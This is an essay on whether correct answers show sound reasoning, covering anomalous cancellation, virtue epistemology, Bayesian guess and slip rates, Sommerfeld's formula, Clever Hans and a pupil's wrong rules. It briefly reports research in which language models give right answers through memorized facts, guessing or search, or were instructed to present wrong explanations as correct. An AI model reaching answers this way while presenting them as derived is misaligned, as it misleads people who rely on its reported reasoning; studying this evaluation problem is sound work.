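# Whether right answers reliably indicate sound reasoning

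## What is being inferred when an answer is right

A right answer is a final answer that matches the truth or, in a test, the answer key. People treat a right answer as evidence about the argument, meaning the steps offered in support of it, and about the person or machine that gave it. Schools award marks on this basis, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to rank their systems. How strong the evidence is depends on what one concludes from it.

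Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger recounts that Haim Shapira once did this in front of a class of engineering students, and none of them remarked on it for more than a minute and a half. The step is invalid. Dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number keeps its value, but striking out a shared digit does not guarantee that. The same step turns 16/65 into 1/5, which is wrong.

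If the digits are a, b and c, the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c), and striking out b leaves a/c. The trick works exactly when the two are equal, which means (10a + b)c = a(10b + c). With 1, 6 and 4, both sides come to 64. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numbers that meet this condition: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 proper fractions of this form with no zero among their digits, so the trick works for about one in ninety. In *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study the same equation in every number base and prove that in a prime base, such as base seven, it has no solutions of this kind apart from trivial ones like 11/11, so the trick's success in base ten is an accident of how people write numbers.

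### Four conclusions from one fraction

Someone who sees 1/4 on a pupil's page might conclude that the argument is sound, that the argument produced the answer, that the pupil will be right about the next fraction, or that the pupil is good at arguments in general. Any of these four claims can be true while others are false.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises, so it establishes its conclusion. If we write out the pupil's rule as a premise ("striking out a digit that top and bottom share leaves the value unchanged"), the argument for 1/4 is valid but unsound, because the premise is false. More often, a false premise leads to a false answer. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models on medical questions, compares two models' explanations of one exam question. The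 explanations match in length, form and confidence, but they differ on one anatomical fact that determines which model gets the answer right.

Whether an argument is sound and whether it produced the answer are separate questions. A pupil who remembers that four sixteens make sixty-four may strike out the sixes in 16/64 as a joke, in which case her answer came from memory and not from the bad argument. A second pupil may strike out the sixes in her head and then, when the teacher asks for working, write that she divided both numbers by 16. Her written argument is sound, but her answer did not come from it. Researchers can create such a mismatch on purpose. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) instructed large language models (LLMs) to answer a question correctly, attach a wrong explanation, and present that explanation as correct.

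Models also reach right answers through flawed steps without being instructed to. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, describes two ways this happens. In one, the model departs from the document and uses something it memorized in training, which happens to match the answer key. In the other, the model makes a mistake, partly recognizes it a step later and changes course. The two should be judged differently, because a self-corrected solution reaches the answer through a good step despite its error, whereas the memorized fact would have given the same answer even if the document had said the opposite.

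A pupil can reason soundly on one fraction and still fail on the next. Suppose a third pupil reduces 16/64 by repeated halving: 8/32, 4/16, 2/8, 1/4. Every step is correct, and the steps produced the answer. But if halving is all he knows, he cannot reduce 15/35. The pupil with the memorized multiplication table, whose written argument was worthless, may do better.

General ability is even harder to infer from a right answer. The halving pupil could learn to find the largest number that divides both top and bottom, reduce every fraction correctly from then on, and still be hopeless at geometry. Likewise, a bad argument does not show that someone is a bad reasoner. *Competence* therefore means a stable ability to reach right answers by sound arguments over a stated range of questions. The claim that someone is "good at reasoning" mostly cannot be tested until somebody specifies that range,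 such as reducing fractions with two-digit numbers.

### How a language model answers and how a benchmark marks it

Developers train a language model on a large body of text until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model answers a question by adding one such piece at a time, using all the text so far as input for the next. If it gives the answer first, it has to work that answer out in the calculations that produce those few pieces of text. If it first writes out some steps, usually called written reasoning or chain of thought, it computes the answer from the question and the steps together. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics after seeing worked examples, or merely after being told to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers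 have trained models to write out steps without being asked.

The reader of an answer may never see that text in its original form. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw version to themselves; when an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, the company released a rewritten summary of its chain of thought. (Whether even the raw text reflects how the model arrived at its answer is a question with a literature of its own.)

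A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to score and compare AI models. The answer key holds a letter, a number or a short phrase for each question. A program compares the model's final answer with the key, or a second model does so where the wording can vary, and the score is the share of answers that match. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, uses this method for most of them. The steps leading to an answer don't affect the score, so the pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes gets the same mark as the pupil who divides the top and bottom by 16.

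*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a 2026 paper, criticizes judging a model's reasoning by its final answers as indirect, and notes that the practice persists even in mathematics, where the argument is supposed to be the whole point. The alternative is to have a person or a model judge whether the solution is sound, which takes more care than it may seem to. For example, one prompt in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* asks the grading model for a single yes or no on whether an answer is correct and comes with correct reasoning, so a "no" doesn't show whether the answer or the reasoning was wrong.

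Answer keys contain errors too. If a key wrongly lists 1/5 as the simplified form of 16/65, a pupil who strikes out the sixes gets the mark, while one who sees that the fraction cannot be reduced does not.

### The road to Larisa and the archer

Plato set out the case for being content with right answers in the *Meno*. A man who knows the way to Larisa, a town in Thessaly, can lead others there, and so can a man who has never been there but has a right opinion about which road to take. In the English text on Perseus, Socrates concludes that true opinion is "as good a guide to rightness of action as knowledge". Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always find the right way, while the man with right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that a man will be right for as long as his opinion is right. They are discussing slightly different things, since Meno is thinking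 of future journeys and Socrates of the present one.

Socrates then explains the difference himself, comparing right opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless they were tied down. An opinion is tied down by "causal reasoning", an account of why the thing is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* interprets this practically, noting that a traveller with a mere true belief may lose confidence and turn back if the road at first seems to lead the wrong way. Similarly, once the pupil sees that striking out digits fails on 16/65, she has no reason left to believe that 16/64 is 1/4, though it is.

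The philosopher Ernest Sosa's *Knowing full well* (2008) treats a belief as a kind of performance, which can succeed at three levels. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the believer formed it competently, and apt if it is true *because* the believer formed it competently. Sosa takes basic knowledge to be apt belief. A performance can be accurate and adroit without being apt. In the stock example, an archer shoots skilfully, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, a second gust blows it back, and it hits the target. As the review of Sosa's later book *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, the shot was accurate and adroit, but its adroitness was not why it hit.

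A test mark records accuracy, which is whether the answer is right. The examiner usually wants to know about aptness, which is whether the answer is right because the pupil reasoned soundly, and the answer alone doesn't show that. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes is accurate but not apt. A pupil who divides the top and bottom by 16 to find the answer is apt, and on this fraction, so is a pupil who can only simplify by halving.

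Aptness does not guarantee that the next answer will be right either, as a later example shows. In Sosa's *Replies to My Critics* (2010), someone looks at a surface while a hidden joker controls both its colour and the light. This time the surface is red and the light is good, but the joker could as easily have put a white surface under red light, which would look the same. Sosa holds that the viewer's belief is apt because good eyesight in good light produced it, although the viewer could easily have been wrong and is in no position to know that he knows. Jonathan Kvanvig, one of the critics Sosa is answering, argued that Sosa's account lets the viewer have this higher kind of knowledge as well. The example still shows that deserving credit for one answer is different from being safe from error on the next, though an examiner might confuse the two.

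### Whether a reliable method is enough

Reliabilists define knowledge, roughly, as true belief that comes from a reliable process. On this view, a true belief counts as knowledge if the method behind it is right often enough over the relevant range, even if nobody can say why the method works. This fits much of what people know. Hardly anyone can explain how they recognize a face, for example.

Linda Zagzebski objects to reliabilism with an analogy, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a good cup of coffee from a machine that regularly makes good coffee is no better than an equally good cup from a machine that seldom does. If a true belief is like the cup, then reliability adds no value to a belief that is already true, and reliabilism cannot explain why knowledge should be worth more than a belief that is true by luck. Zagzebski concludes that knowing has to include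 the source of the belief as well as the belief. Sosa gives a related answer. According to the review of *A Virtue Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that the process behind a product does not make the product better, but holds that the process behind a performance can make the performance better. A skilled archer's bull's-eye is a better shot than a lucky beginner's, even though both arrows land in the same place.

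Some reliabilists reply that a reliably formed belief has practical benefits beyond being true. John Greco narrows the theory so that only stable traits of the thinker count, which rules out processes that just happen to be reliable for a while. J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis attack the coffee argument by arguing that if reliability adds nothing to a true belief, then by the same reasoning it adds nothing to a false one, and it would seem to follow that having good grounds is never worth anything. (Their argument has its own critics.) Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, denies that knowing is better than truly believing and attributes the contrary impression to a confusion of expected value with actual value. On this view, a reliable coffee machine is the better one to own because it is more likely to make good coffee tomorrow, but its reliability doesn't improve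 a cup it has already made.

For anyone who uses right answers as evidence, Dutant's distinction makes the dispute matter much less, because an examiner nearly always wants to know whether future answers will be right. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as the "relevant range". Striking out the sixes gives the right value for 16/64, 166/664, 1666/6664 and so on, and Saha and colleagues prove that working cases extend by repeating the middle digit. Tested on that series alone, the method is perfectly reliable. We can tell that it is likely to fail at 16/65 only by examining the reason offered for the answer. Of the arguments for caring about reasons, this is the best one that a reliabilist can also accept. Reasons also matter to people who want the argument for its own sake, such as a mathematician who reads a proof to reuse its method and gets nothing from a right conclusion if the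 proof is bad.

There is still a strong practical case for caring only about answers. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the structures of proteins. It relies on statistical associations that nobody can explain, yet its predictions seem to work. A rule requiring an intelligible argument for every result would have excluded it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the aim is to solve problems that matter, and that discussing what the models can do is more productive than discounting it because of how they do it. Where there is an easy independent check, as when a program either runs or fails, it can matter very little how the answer was produced. Someone who needs only the value of 16/64 and can check 1/4 by multiplying 16 by 4 has no reason to ask how the answer was found.

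Mitchell wants the right answer for the right reason because she thinks trust depends on it, including in fields where no such check exists. Medicine is one of those fields, since a clinic has no answer key for a new patient. Zhu, a researcher quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*, similarly says that a clinic cannot rely on AI systems that get a case right by a lucky guess.

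## How much a right answer should raise confidence

A clinic that worries about lucky guesses has to ask how often they happen, because a true conclusion, such as the pupil's 1/4, proves nothing about the premises or steps that led to it. A false conclusion does prove that some premise is false or some step is invalid, even before anyone has found which, since a sound argument always has a true conclusion.

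A wrong answer shows that there is an error but not where it is. A pupil who learns that 16/65 is not 1/5 still has to go back through her working. A second error can also cancel the first, leaving a right answer with no sign of either. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025), a paper about lucky successes in physics, opens with Bishop George Berkeley's 1734 complaint about the mathematicians of his day. Berkeley wrote that one error alone would have spoiled their solution, but a "twofold mistake" brought them to the truth, though not to science.

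### From proof to probability

A right answer can be good evidence of sound reasoning if unsound reasoning seldom produces one. Suppose 200 pupils answer a question with four options. Half of them reason soundly and all get it right. The other 100 guess, and about 25 of them pick the right option. The probability that a randomly chosen pupil reasoned soundly is 0.50. Among the 125 pupils who answered correctly, it is 100/125, or 0.80.

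To put this generally, let p be the probability that the reasoning is sound, as we judge it before seeing the answer. Let g be the accidental success rate, which is the probability that unsound reasoning ends in the right answer anyway. Sound reasoning always succeeds, so it contributes p to the total probability of a right answer, and unsound reasoning contributes (1 − p)g. After a right answer, the probability that the reasoning is sound is

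p / (p + (1 − p)g)

This is a simple case of Bayes' theorem, which is easier to use with odds. Before the answer is seen, the odds that the reasoning is sound are p to (1 − p), and a right answer multiplies them by 1/g. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable a right answer is if the reasoning is sound than if it is not. With four options and blind guessing, it is 4.

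| Probability of soundness before the answer | After a right answer, g = 1 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.998 |

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind an answer is sound. If sound reasoning always gives the right answer and unsound reasoning gives it 25% of the time, a right answer roughly triples the examiner's confidence, to 31%. The reasoning is still more likely to be unsound than sound.

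In practice, g, the chance that unsound reasoning gives a right answer, is hard to estimate because it averages over all the ways someone might go wrong. For a pupil who strikes out digits, g is about 1/90 on a fraction drawn at random, but 1 on 16/64. A pupil who can rule out two of four options and guesses between the rest has a g of 0.5, and one who remembers the answer from last year's paper has a g near 1. If 1/5 is among the four choices for 16/65, most pupils who reason badly will take it, and g can drop well below the 0.25 expected from random guessing.

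Researchers can lower g by choosing their questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) studied AI models' solutions to physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam. To make lucky guesses rarer, the study kept only questions that require an exact answer, which left 144 of 178 text-only questions. It then dropped those that did not need several steps of physical reasoning, including pure recall questions, which left 99.

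But requiring an exact answer rules out only blind guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) has an AI auditor look for solutions in which search, guessing, recall or bare assertion replaces the derivation at an essential step. A model that tries numbers until one fits can have a high g even on a question that nobody could answer with a blind guess. The marking rule also affects g. The same paper accepts a numerical answer within 5 per cent of the key, which sensibly allows for rounding but also lets through a calculation that wrongly ignores a 3 per cent effect. So g should be measured, because the number of answer options gives at best a first estimate.

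### When sound reasoners slip

A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, but a competent person can copy a digit wrongly. If we want to know whether the reasoner has a sound method, and not just whether this one argument is sound, we need a slip rate s, the probability of a wrong answer despite a sound method. The formula becomes

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g)

With p at 0.5, g at 0.25 and s at 0.1, a right answer raises the probability of a sound method from 0.5 to 0.78, compared with 0.80 if slips were impossible. Slips make a larger difference after a wrong answer, when the probability falls to 0.12 instead of zero.

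In this example a wrong answer multiplies the odds against a sound method by 7.5, while a right answer multiplies the odds in favour by only 3.6, so failure still counts for more than success. But on a question that almost nobody gets right by accident, one success can outweigh one failure. If g is 0.01 and s stays at 0.1, a right answer multiplies the odds in favour by 90, while a wrong answer multiplies the odds against by 9.9. The asymmetry between true and false conclusions always holds for arguments, because it is a matter of logic, but for reasoners it depends on whether slips are rarer than accidental right answers.

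Tutoring software does this calculation routinely. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a program estimates the probability that a pupil has mastered a skill, such as reducing fractions. After each answer, it updates that probability using a guess rate and a slip rate, then raises it to allow for the chance that the pupil learned the skill from the attempt. In the most common version, each skill has one guess rate and one slip rate for all pupils, so the program overestimates the mastery of a pupil who is unusually good at guessing.

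### Why a harder question may be a worse test

People are usually more impressed by a right answer to a hard question. Whether they should be depends on how p and g change with difficulty.

Suppose that 80 per cent of pupils reason soundly on an easy four-option question and 10 per cent on a hard one. The chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.25 for both. After a right answer, the probability that the pupil reasoned soundly is 0.94 on the easy question and 0.31 on the hard one. The likelihood ratio is 4 both times, so a right answer is equally strong evidence of sound reasoning on either question. We end up much less sure on the hard question because so few pupils reason soundly on it that most right answers are lucky guesses.

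The hard question is the better test only if g falls by a larger factor than the odds of soundness. If p drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the odds drop from 1 to 1/9, so g must fall by more than a factor of nine, from 0.25 to below about 0.028. Making the problem harder may not do that, but asking for a written number instead of a choice among four often will. If unsound reasoning produces the right number only once in a thousand tries, a right answer raises the probability of sound reasoning from 0.1 to 0.99. The intuition about hard questions is therefore often correct for open problems with one precise answer and often wrong for multiple choice.

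### A run of right answers

If successes are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. For a pupil who starts at p = 0.1, one right answer to a four-option question raises the probability to 0.31. Three right answers multiply the starting odds by 64, which brings the probability to 0.88, and four bring it to 0.97.

Independence here means that, among unsound reasoners, those who got the last question right are no more likely than the rest to get the next one right. This holds for pure guessers but generally not for people who follow a wrong rule. If the wrong rule gives the same answer as the right one on every question in the test, g is 1 for each question and the test cannot detect the wrong rule.

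Even a few such people limit what we can learn from a test. Suppose that of 100 pupils, 50 reason soundly, 45 guess among four options, and 5 follow a wrong rule that happens to fit every question. After ten questions, practically all the guessers have made a mistake. The perfect scorers are the 50 sound pupils and the 5 with the wrong rule, so the probability that a perfect scorer is sound is 50/55, or 0.91. Another hundred questions of the same kind would not change that probability. An examiner who worked out the average g for the unsound pupils (0.325) and multiplied as if successes were independent would put the chance that a perfect scorer is unsound at about 1 in 76,000, when it is actually 1 in 11. More questions help only if the wrong rule gives a different answer on some of them, and writing such a question requires either thinking of the wrong rule or being lucky.

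Rival theories sometimes have the same observable consequences, which philosophers of science call *underdetermination*. Pizzochero mentions the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of Newton's mechanics, which makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed, so no number of successful predictions favours one version over the other.

### How examiners model guessing

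*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that examiners use to estimate ability from test answers. It treats each question, or item, as having its own difficulty. In the three-parameter model, a candidate of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale as ability. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. The guessing parameter, c, is the success rate of candidates with very low ability. If an item has a = 1 and c = 0.25, a candidate whose ability matches the difficulty has a probability of 0.625 of getting it right, halfway between 0.25 and 1. The probability is 0.34 for a candidate two units below the difficulty and 0.91 for a candidate two units above it.

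If we write K for the fraction 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), the whole expression becomes K + (1 − K)c. This is the denominator of the update formula, with K in place of p and c in place of g. If we interpret K as the probability that the candidate can really solve the item, the probability that a right answer was more than a guess is 0.12/0.34, or 0.35, for the weak candidate and 0.97 for the strong one.

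A program that estimates ability by finding the θ that makes a candidate's answers most probable uses the same ratio, weighting each item by a multiplied by K / (K + (1 − K)c). A weak candidate's right answer to a hard item therefore adds little to the estimate. Two candidates with seven right answers out of ten can receive different ability estimates, with a higher estimate for the one who got the easy items right than for the one who missed them and got the hard ones right.

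This corrects well for guessing, but θ is still estimated from right and wrong answers, so it isn't a direct measure of competence even though it is called "ability". The model assumes that candidates of equal ability succeed independently on different items. The pupils whose wrong rule fits every item violate that assumption, and their perfect scores give them the same high estimates as the pupils who reason soundly.

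### One lucky person in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one person will, and the probability that at least one does is 62 per cent.

Someone who meets only the perfect scorer may think that ten right answers in a row can hardly be luck. If he starts from p = 0.5, the formula takes him to 0.999. The likelihood ratio of 1,024 is correct, but his starting p is too high. If one person in 1,000 knows the answers, we should expect about one perfect score from knowledge and about one from luck among every 1,000 people, so a perfect scorer is about as likely to be lucky as competent. If nobody in the crowd knows the answers, the perfect scorer is certainly lucky. Ten new questions would help tell the two apart, because a guesser will almost certainly get at least one wrong.

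The problem also arises when a model attempts one question many times. Suppose someone runs a language model 64 times and shows only a run whose answer matched the key. If every run is unsound, g is 0.05 for each, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one gives the right answer is still 96 per cent. The reader needs to know how many runs there were.

Van Fraassen used selection to explain why science succeeds. In Pizzochero's account of the debate, he compared theories to animals in a jungle where only the successful survive, so it is unsurprising that our current theories are successful. Jarrett Leplin objected that this explains how we come to have successful theories but not why those particular theories succeed. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the ten questions, where selection explains why we are talking to a winner but leaves open whether he won because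 he knew the answers.

### After reading the argument

A reader who could check an argument perfectly would learn nothing about its soundness from being told that its answer is right. If she found every premise true and every step valid, she would already know that the conclusion is true. If she found an invalid step, a right answer wouldn't make that step valid.

Real readers sometimes miss errors, so a right answer can still raise their confidence in a solution they have approved. Suppose half of all solutions are sound, and a reader approves every sound one and one in five of the unsound ones. When she approves a solution, the probability that it is sound is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. If g is 0.25, learning that the answer is right raises the odds from 5 to 20 and the probability to 0.95. The right answer raises confidence less for a reader who approves fewer unsound solutions, and not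 at all for one who approves none.

The calculation assumes that the errors she missed are as likely as any others to spoil the answer, but they may be less likely to do so. An error that escapes a careful reader may be small or may not affect the result, in which case g is higher for the solutions that reach this stage. If g is 0.6, the right answer raises her confidence only to 0.89. She also has to judge the argument before she sees the answer, or as if she had not seen it, because otherwise she may count the answer's correctness twice.

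A wrong answer is more useful at this point. It proves that she has missed something, provided the answer key is correct, and she can go back and look for it.

### Sommerfeld's formula

Some errors escape every reader of the time because nobody has yet discovered the missing premise. The best-known example in physics concerns the light hydrogen emits, which consists of a few sharply defined colours, or spectral lines. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained these lines by supposing that the electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits and emits light when it jumps from one to another. But Albert Michelson had found in 1887 that one of the main lines is really two lines close together, a splitting physicists call the fine structure.

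Eckert (2013), in *How Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model of the atom (1913-1916)*, follows the Munich physicist Arnold Sommerfeld towards an explanation through his letters. Sommerfeld let the electron move in ellipses as well as circles. He then set two conditions, one on the motion around the nucleus and one on the motion towards and away from it, each of which allows only whole-number multiples of Planck's constant. If n and n′ are the two whole numbers, the energy at first depended only on their sum, and orbits with the same sum produced the same line. Next he brought in relativity, according to which the electron's mass changes with its speed. The ellipse then no longer closes and slowly turns, and orbits with the same sum differ slightly in energy, so the line splits. He presented this to the Bavarian Academy on 8 January 1916, in a memoir published in English as *The fine structure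 of Hydrogen and Hydrogen-like lines* (2014). In March his assistant Wilhelm Lenz, writing from the Western front, sent him a compact form of the result. For the energy of hydrogen it amounts to

E = mc² / √(1 + α² / (n′ + √(n² − α²))²)

where m is the mass of the electron, c is the speed of light and α is a constant of about 1/137.

The hydrogen lines were too blurred for a good test. But the splitting grows with the fourth power of the nuclear charge, so it should be sixteen times larger in helium that has lost one electron. Friedrich Paschen's measurements of helium agreed with the theory.

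In 1928 Paul Dirac published a new equation for the electron. C. G. Darwin and Walter Gordon solved it for hydrogen that year and got exactly Sommerfeld's formula, as *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (Barley, Ruffing and Suslov, 2025) recounts. But Dirac's theory has no orbits. Its electron behaves as a wave and has *spin*, an angular momentum of its own, and physicists normally attribute the fine structure to the interaction between the spin and the electron's motion. Sommerfeld didn't know about spin, which was discovered about a decade after he derived his formula.

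Keppeler, in *Torus quantization for spinning particles*, explains the match as a cancellation. Treating the electron as a wave adds one half to each of Sommerfeld's whole numbers. Spin adds or subtracts another half, which makes the result a whole number again, so leaving out both corrections gives the same energies. Keppeler calls this "a freak of nature", and many earlier physicists took a similar view.

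Erwin Schrödinger made only one of the corrections. His first wave equation for hydrogen included relativity but not spin, which left half-integers in the energy formula. The figures in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024) imply that this equation makes the splitting of the second energy level 8/3 times as large as it should be. Schrödinger withdrew the paper and published a version without relativity. A test that marked only the answer would have passed Sommerfeld and failed Schrödinger, even though Schrödinger was right about something important that Sommerfeld had missed.

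Sommerfeld's theory did less well on related questions. As Keppeler points out, his method could not give the correct number of states at each energy. It also did not determine which jumps between orbits occur. Drawing on the historian Helge Kragh, Vickers (2018) reports in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* that between 1916 and 1926 physicists tried six versions of the theory with different rules for the jumps, and that each had some flaw. Most physicists considered these problems minor because the theory agreed so well with Paschen's measurements.

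Vickers doubts that Sommerfeld succeeded because two errors cancelled. Spin can't be removed from Dirac's theory to see what error its absence causes, because it follows automatically from making the theory fit relativity. The slow turning of the ellipse enters Sommerfeld's theory in the same way and plays the same mathematical role. On this view, Sommerfeld had the right structure but was wrong about what had that structure. Schrödinger's failure seems to count against this view, but Vickers notes that Schrödinger's equation was not a proper way of making quantum mechanics relativistic. Sommerfeld's argument was unsound whether or not errors cancelled, because it assumed that electrons travel along ellipses, so the dispute is about how much luck it needed.

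Vickers also makes a point about probability that doesn't depend on the outcome. Several different sets of assumptions lead to the same energy levels, so the chance of getting them from a wrong theory (g) was higher than it seemed. The success should therefore have raised confidence in Sommerfeld's theory by less. Vickers adds that most of the increase should go to the mathematical structure and a little to the orbits. Dividing the increase unevenly is a sensible way to treat any long argument that ends in a right answer.

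The philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a coincidence or a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true, in other words, that g is tiny. Pizzochero answers with Paul Drude's 1900 theory of metals. Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas and predicted the ratio of a metal's heat conductivity to its electrical conductivity to within a factor of two of the measured value. His values for the electrons' speed and heat capacity were both wrong. Either error alone would have put the prediction off by a factor of about a hundred, but the two offset each other.

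A reviewer of Pizzochero's paper replied that one such case is like a student who gets a high mark by cheating, which is no reason to doubt that high marks generally come from understanding. The reviewer is right about students in general, because one cheat barely changes g for a whole school. But the argument doesn't help Drude's theory, because physicists have already found the two errors in it.

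## Tests that change the question to expose a wrong method

A tester can expose a suspected wrong method by asking a question on which it and the sound method give different answers. Drude's two errors offset each other only in the ratio of the two conductivities, so a question about the electrons' heat capacity alone would have shown that his theory was wrong. The same approach works on pupils, horses and language models.

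Suppose a child believes that longer decimals are larger. She correctly picks 0.45 over 0.3, but she also picks 0.45 over 0.6. If her teacher compares a one-digit decimal with a two-digit one and draws all the digits at random from 1 to 9, the child's rule gives the right answer in five cases out of nine, so g, the chance that unsound reasoning gives a right answer, is about 0.56. The teacher can learn more by choosing digits that make the rule fail. In a class where half the children compare decimals properly and half go by length, everyone gets 0.45 against 0.3 right, so a right answer leaves the probability of a sound method at 0.5. A right answer on 0.45 against 0.6 raises it almost to 1.

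Another child may believe that shorter decimals are larger. She correctly picks 0.6 over 0.45 but wrongly picks 0.3 over 0.45. The teacher therefore needs both questions, and a child who answers both correctly could still be using a third wrong rule that nobody has thought of.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse named Clever Hans drew crowds in a Berlin courtyard by answering questions with taps of his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was convinced that Hans could read, count and calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst saw a simple way to check, which was to ask Hans questions when nobody nearby knew the answer. Hans could still get a sum right if he could add, but not if he relied on his questioner for the answer.

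In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes asking the horse each kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Hans tapped the right number for 98 per cent of the 42 number cards that the questioner had seen, but for 8 per cent of the 49 that no person had seen. In one run he tapped 14 for an unseen 8, then tapped 8 when von Osten knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing the totals.

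Across all the series, Hans was right 90 to 100 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10 per cent when he did not. Pfungst attributed those few correct answers to chance. He alternated the two conditions, so fatigue or an unfamiliar tent could not explain the failures.

Pfungst did not yet know what Hans was responding to, but he did not need to, because the test would have exposed any method that relied on the questioner, whether through sight, hearing or smell. To find out which sense Hans was using, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in only two of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten jerked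 his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten was unaware of making these movements. Once Pfungst knew the signs, he could make Hans tap any number he liked.

This experiment was easy to get wrong. When Pfungst asked on which weekday certain dates fell, Hans got 4 of 14 right, but the horse's keeper happened to be standing nearby and knew those four answers. Hans failed with more distant dates that the keeper could not work out. An earlier set of blinders was so small that in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72 per cent of those 39 trials. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight and took them as proof that Hans did not need to see anyone.

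Von Osten had a theory that Hans could hear a question spoken only in the mind. He tested it by closing his nose and mouth, which he thought would stop the sound of his inner speech, and Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong. When he left a way for the sound to get out, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got right answers either way, even when he did not think the question at all. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, since von Osten both predicted when the horse would fail and gave it the signals.

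### Benny's rules

Unlike Hans, who took his answers from the questioner, Benny, a twelve-year-old in an American school, had made up his own rules. His teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics. The education researcher Stanley Erlwanger met him while visiting his class to help struggling children. The class used Individually Prescribed Instruction, a programme in which pupils worked alone and moved on after scoring at least 80 per cent on a test. An aide marked the tests against an answer key. Benny had used the programme since second grade and had completed more units than most of his class.

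*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes how Benny explained his work when asked. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and then placed the decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2. This method gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and he saw nothing wrong with that.

Some of his rules worked on whole classes of exercises. To multiply decimals, he multiplied the digits as whole numbers and then counted the decimal places in the question. This is the standard school method, and it correctly gave him 8 × .4 = 3.2 and .2 × .3 × .4 = .024. But he also counted the places when he added, so he got .3 + .4 = .07. When fractions had the same denominator, he correctly added the numerators and kept the denominator. When the denominators differed, he often added them as well, which gave 2/1 + 1/2 = 3/3 = 1. A test on multiplying decimals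 or on adding tenths written as fractions would not have exposed these errors.

The answer key also gave Benny a reason to keep his wrong rules. It had only one form of each answer, so if it listed 1/2, the aide marked 2/4 wrong. Benny correctly saw that this was unfair, but he also concluded that when his answer differed from the key's, the two were usually the same answer in different forms. He gave 1.0 as the answer to 2 + .8 and 2 8/10 as the answer to 2 + 8/10, and considered them the same answer "no matter what the key says". If he scored below 80 per cent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. When he passed, he did so partly because he had become good at predicting the key.

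Erlwanger taught Benny twice a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny still said that .3 + .4 was .07, although he gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10. Asking for the same sum in decimals and in fractions exposes his rule without anyone telling him the answer. Benny came across a similar test on his own. He knew that his height of 157.5 cm and a friend's height of 145.5 cm added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30. That bothered him, and he began looking for an explanation.

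Benny is one pupil, and Erlwanger does not estimate how many others passed this way. He blames the programme for rewarding right answers however a pupil reached them, but allows that other things probably contributed. The case shows that a pupil can pass for years while using rules that fail on .3 + .4. Erlwanger let Benny talk and learned from that which questions to ask, which is one way to find such rules.

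### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

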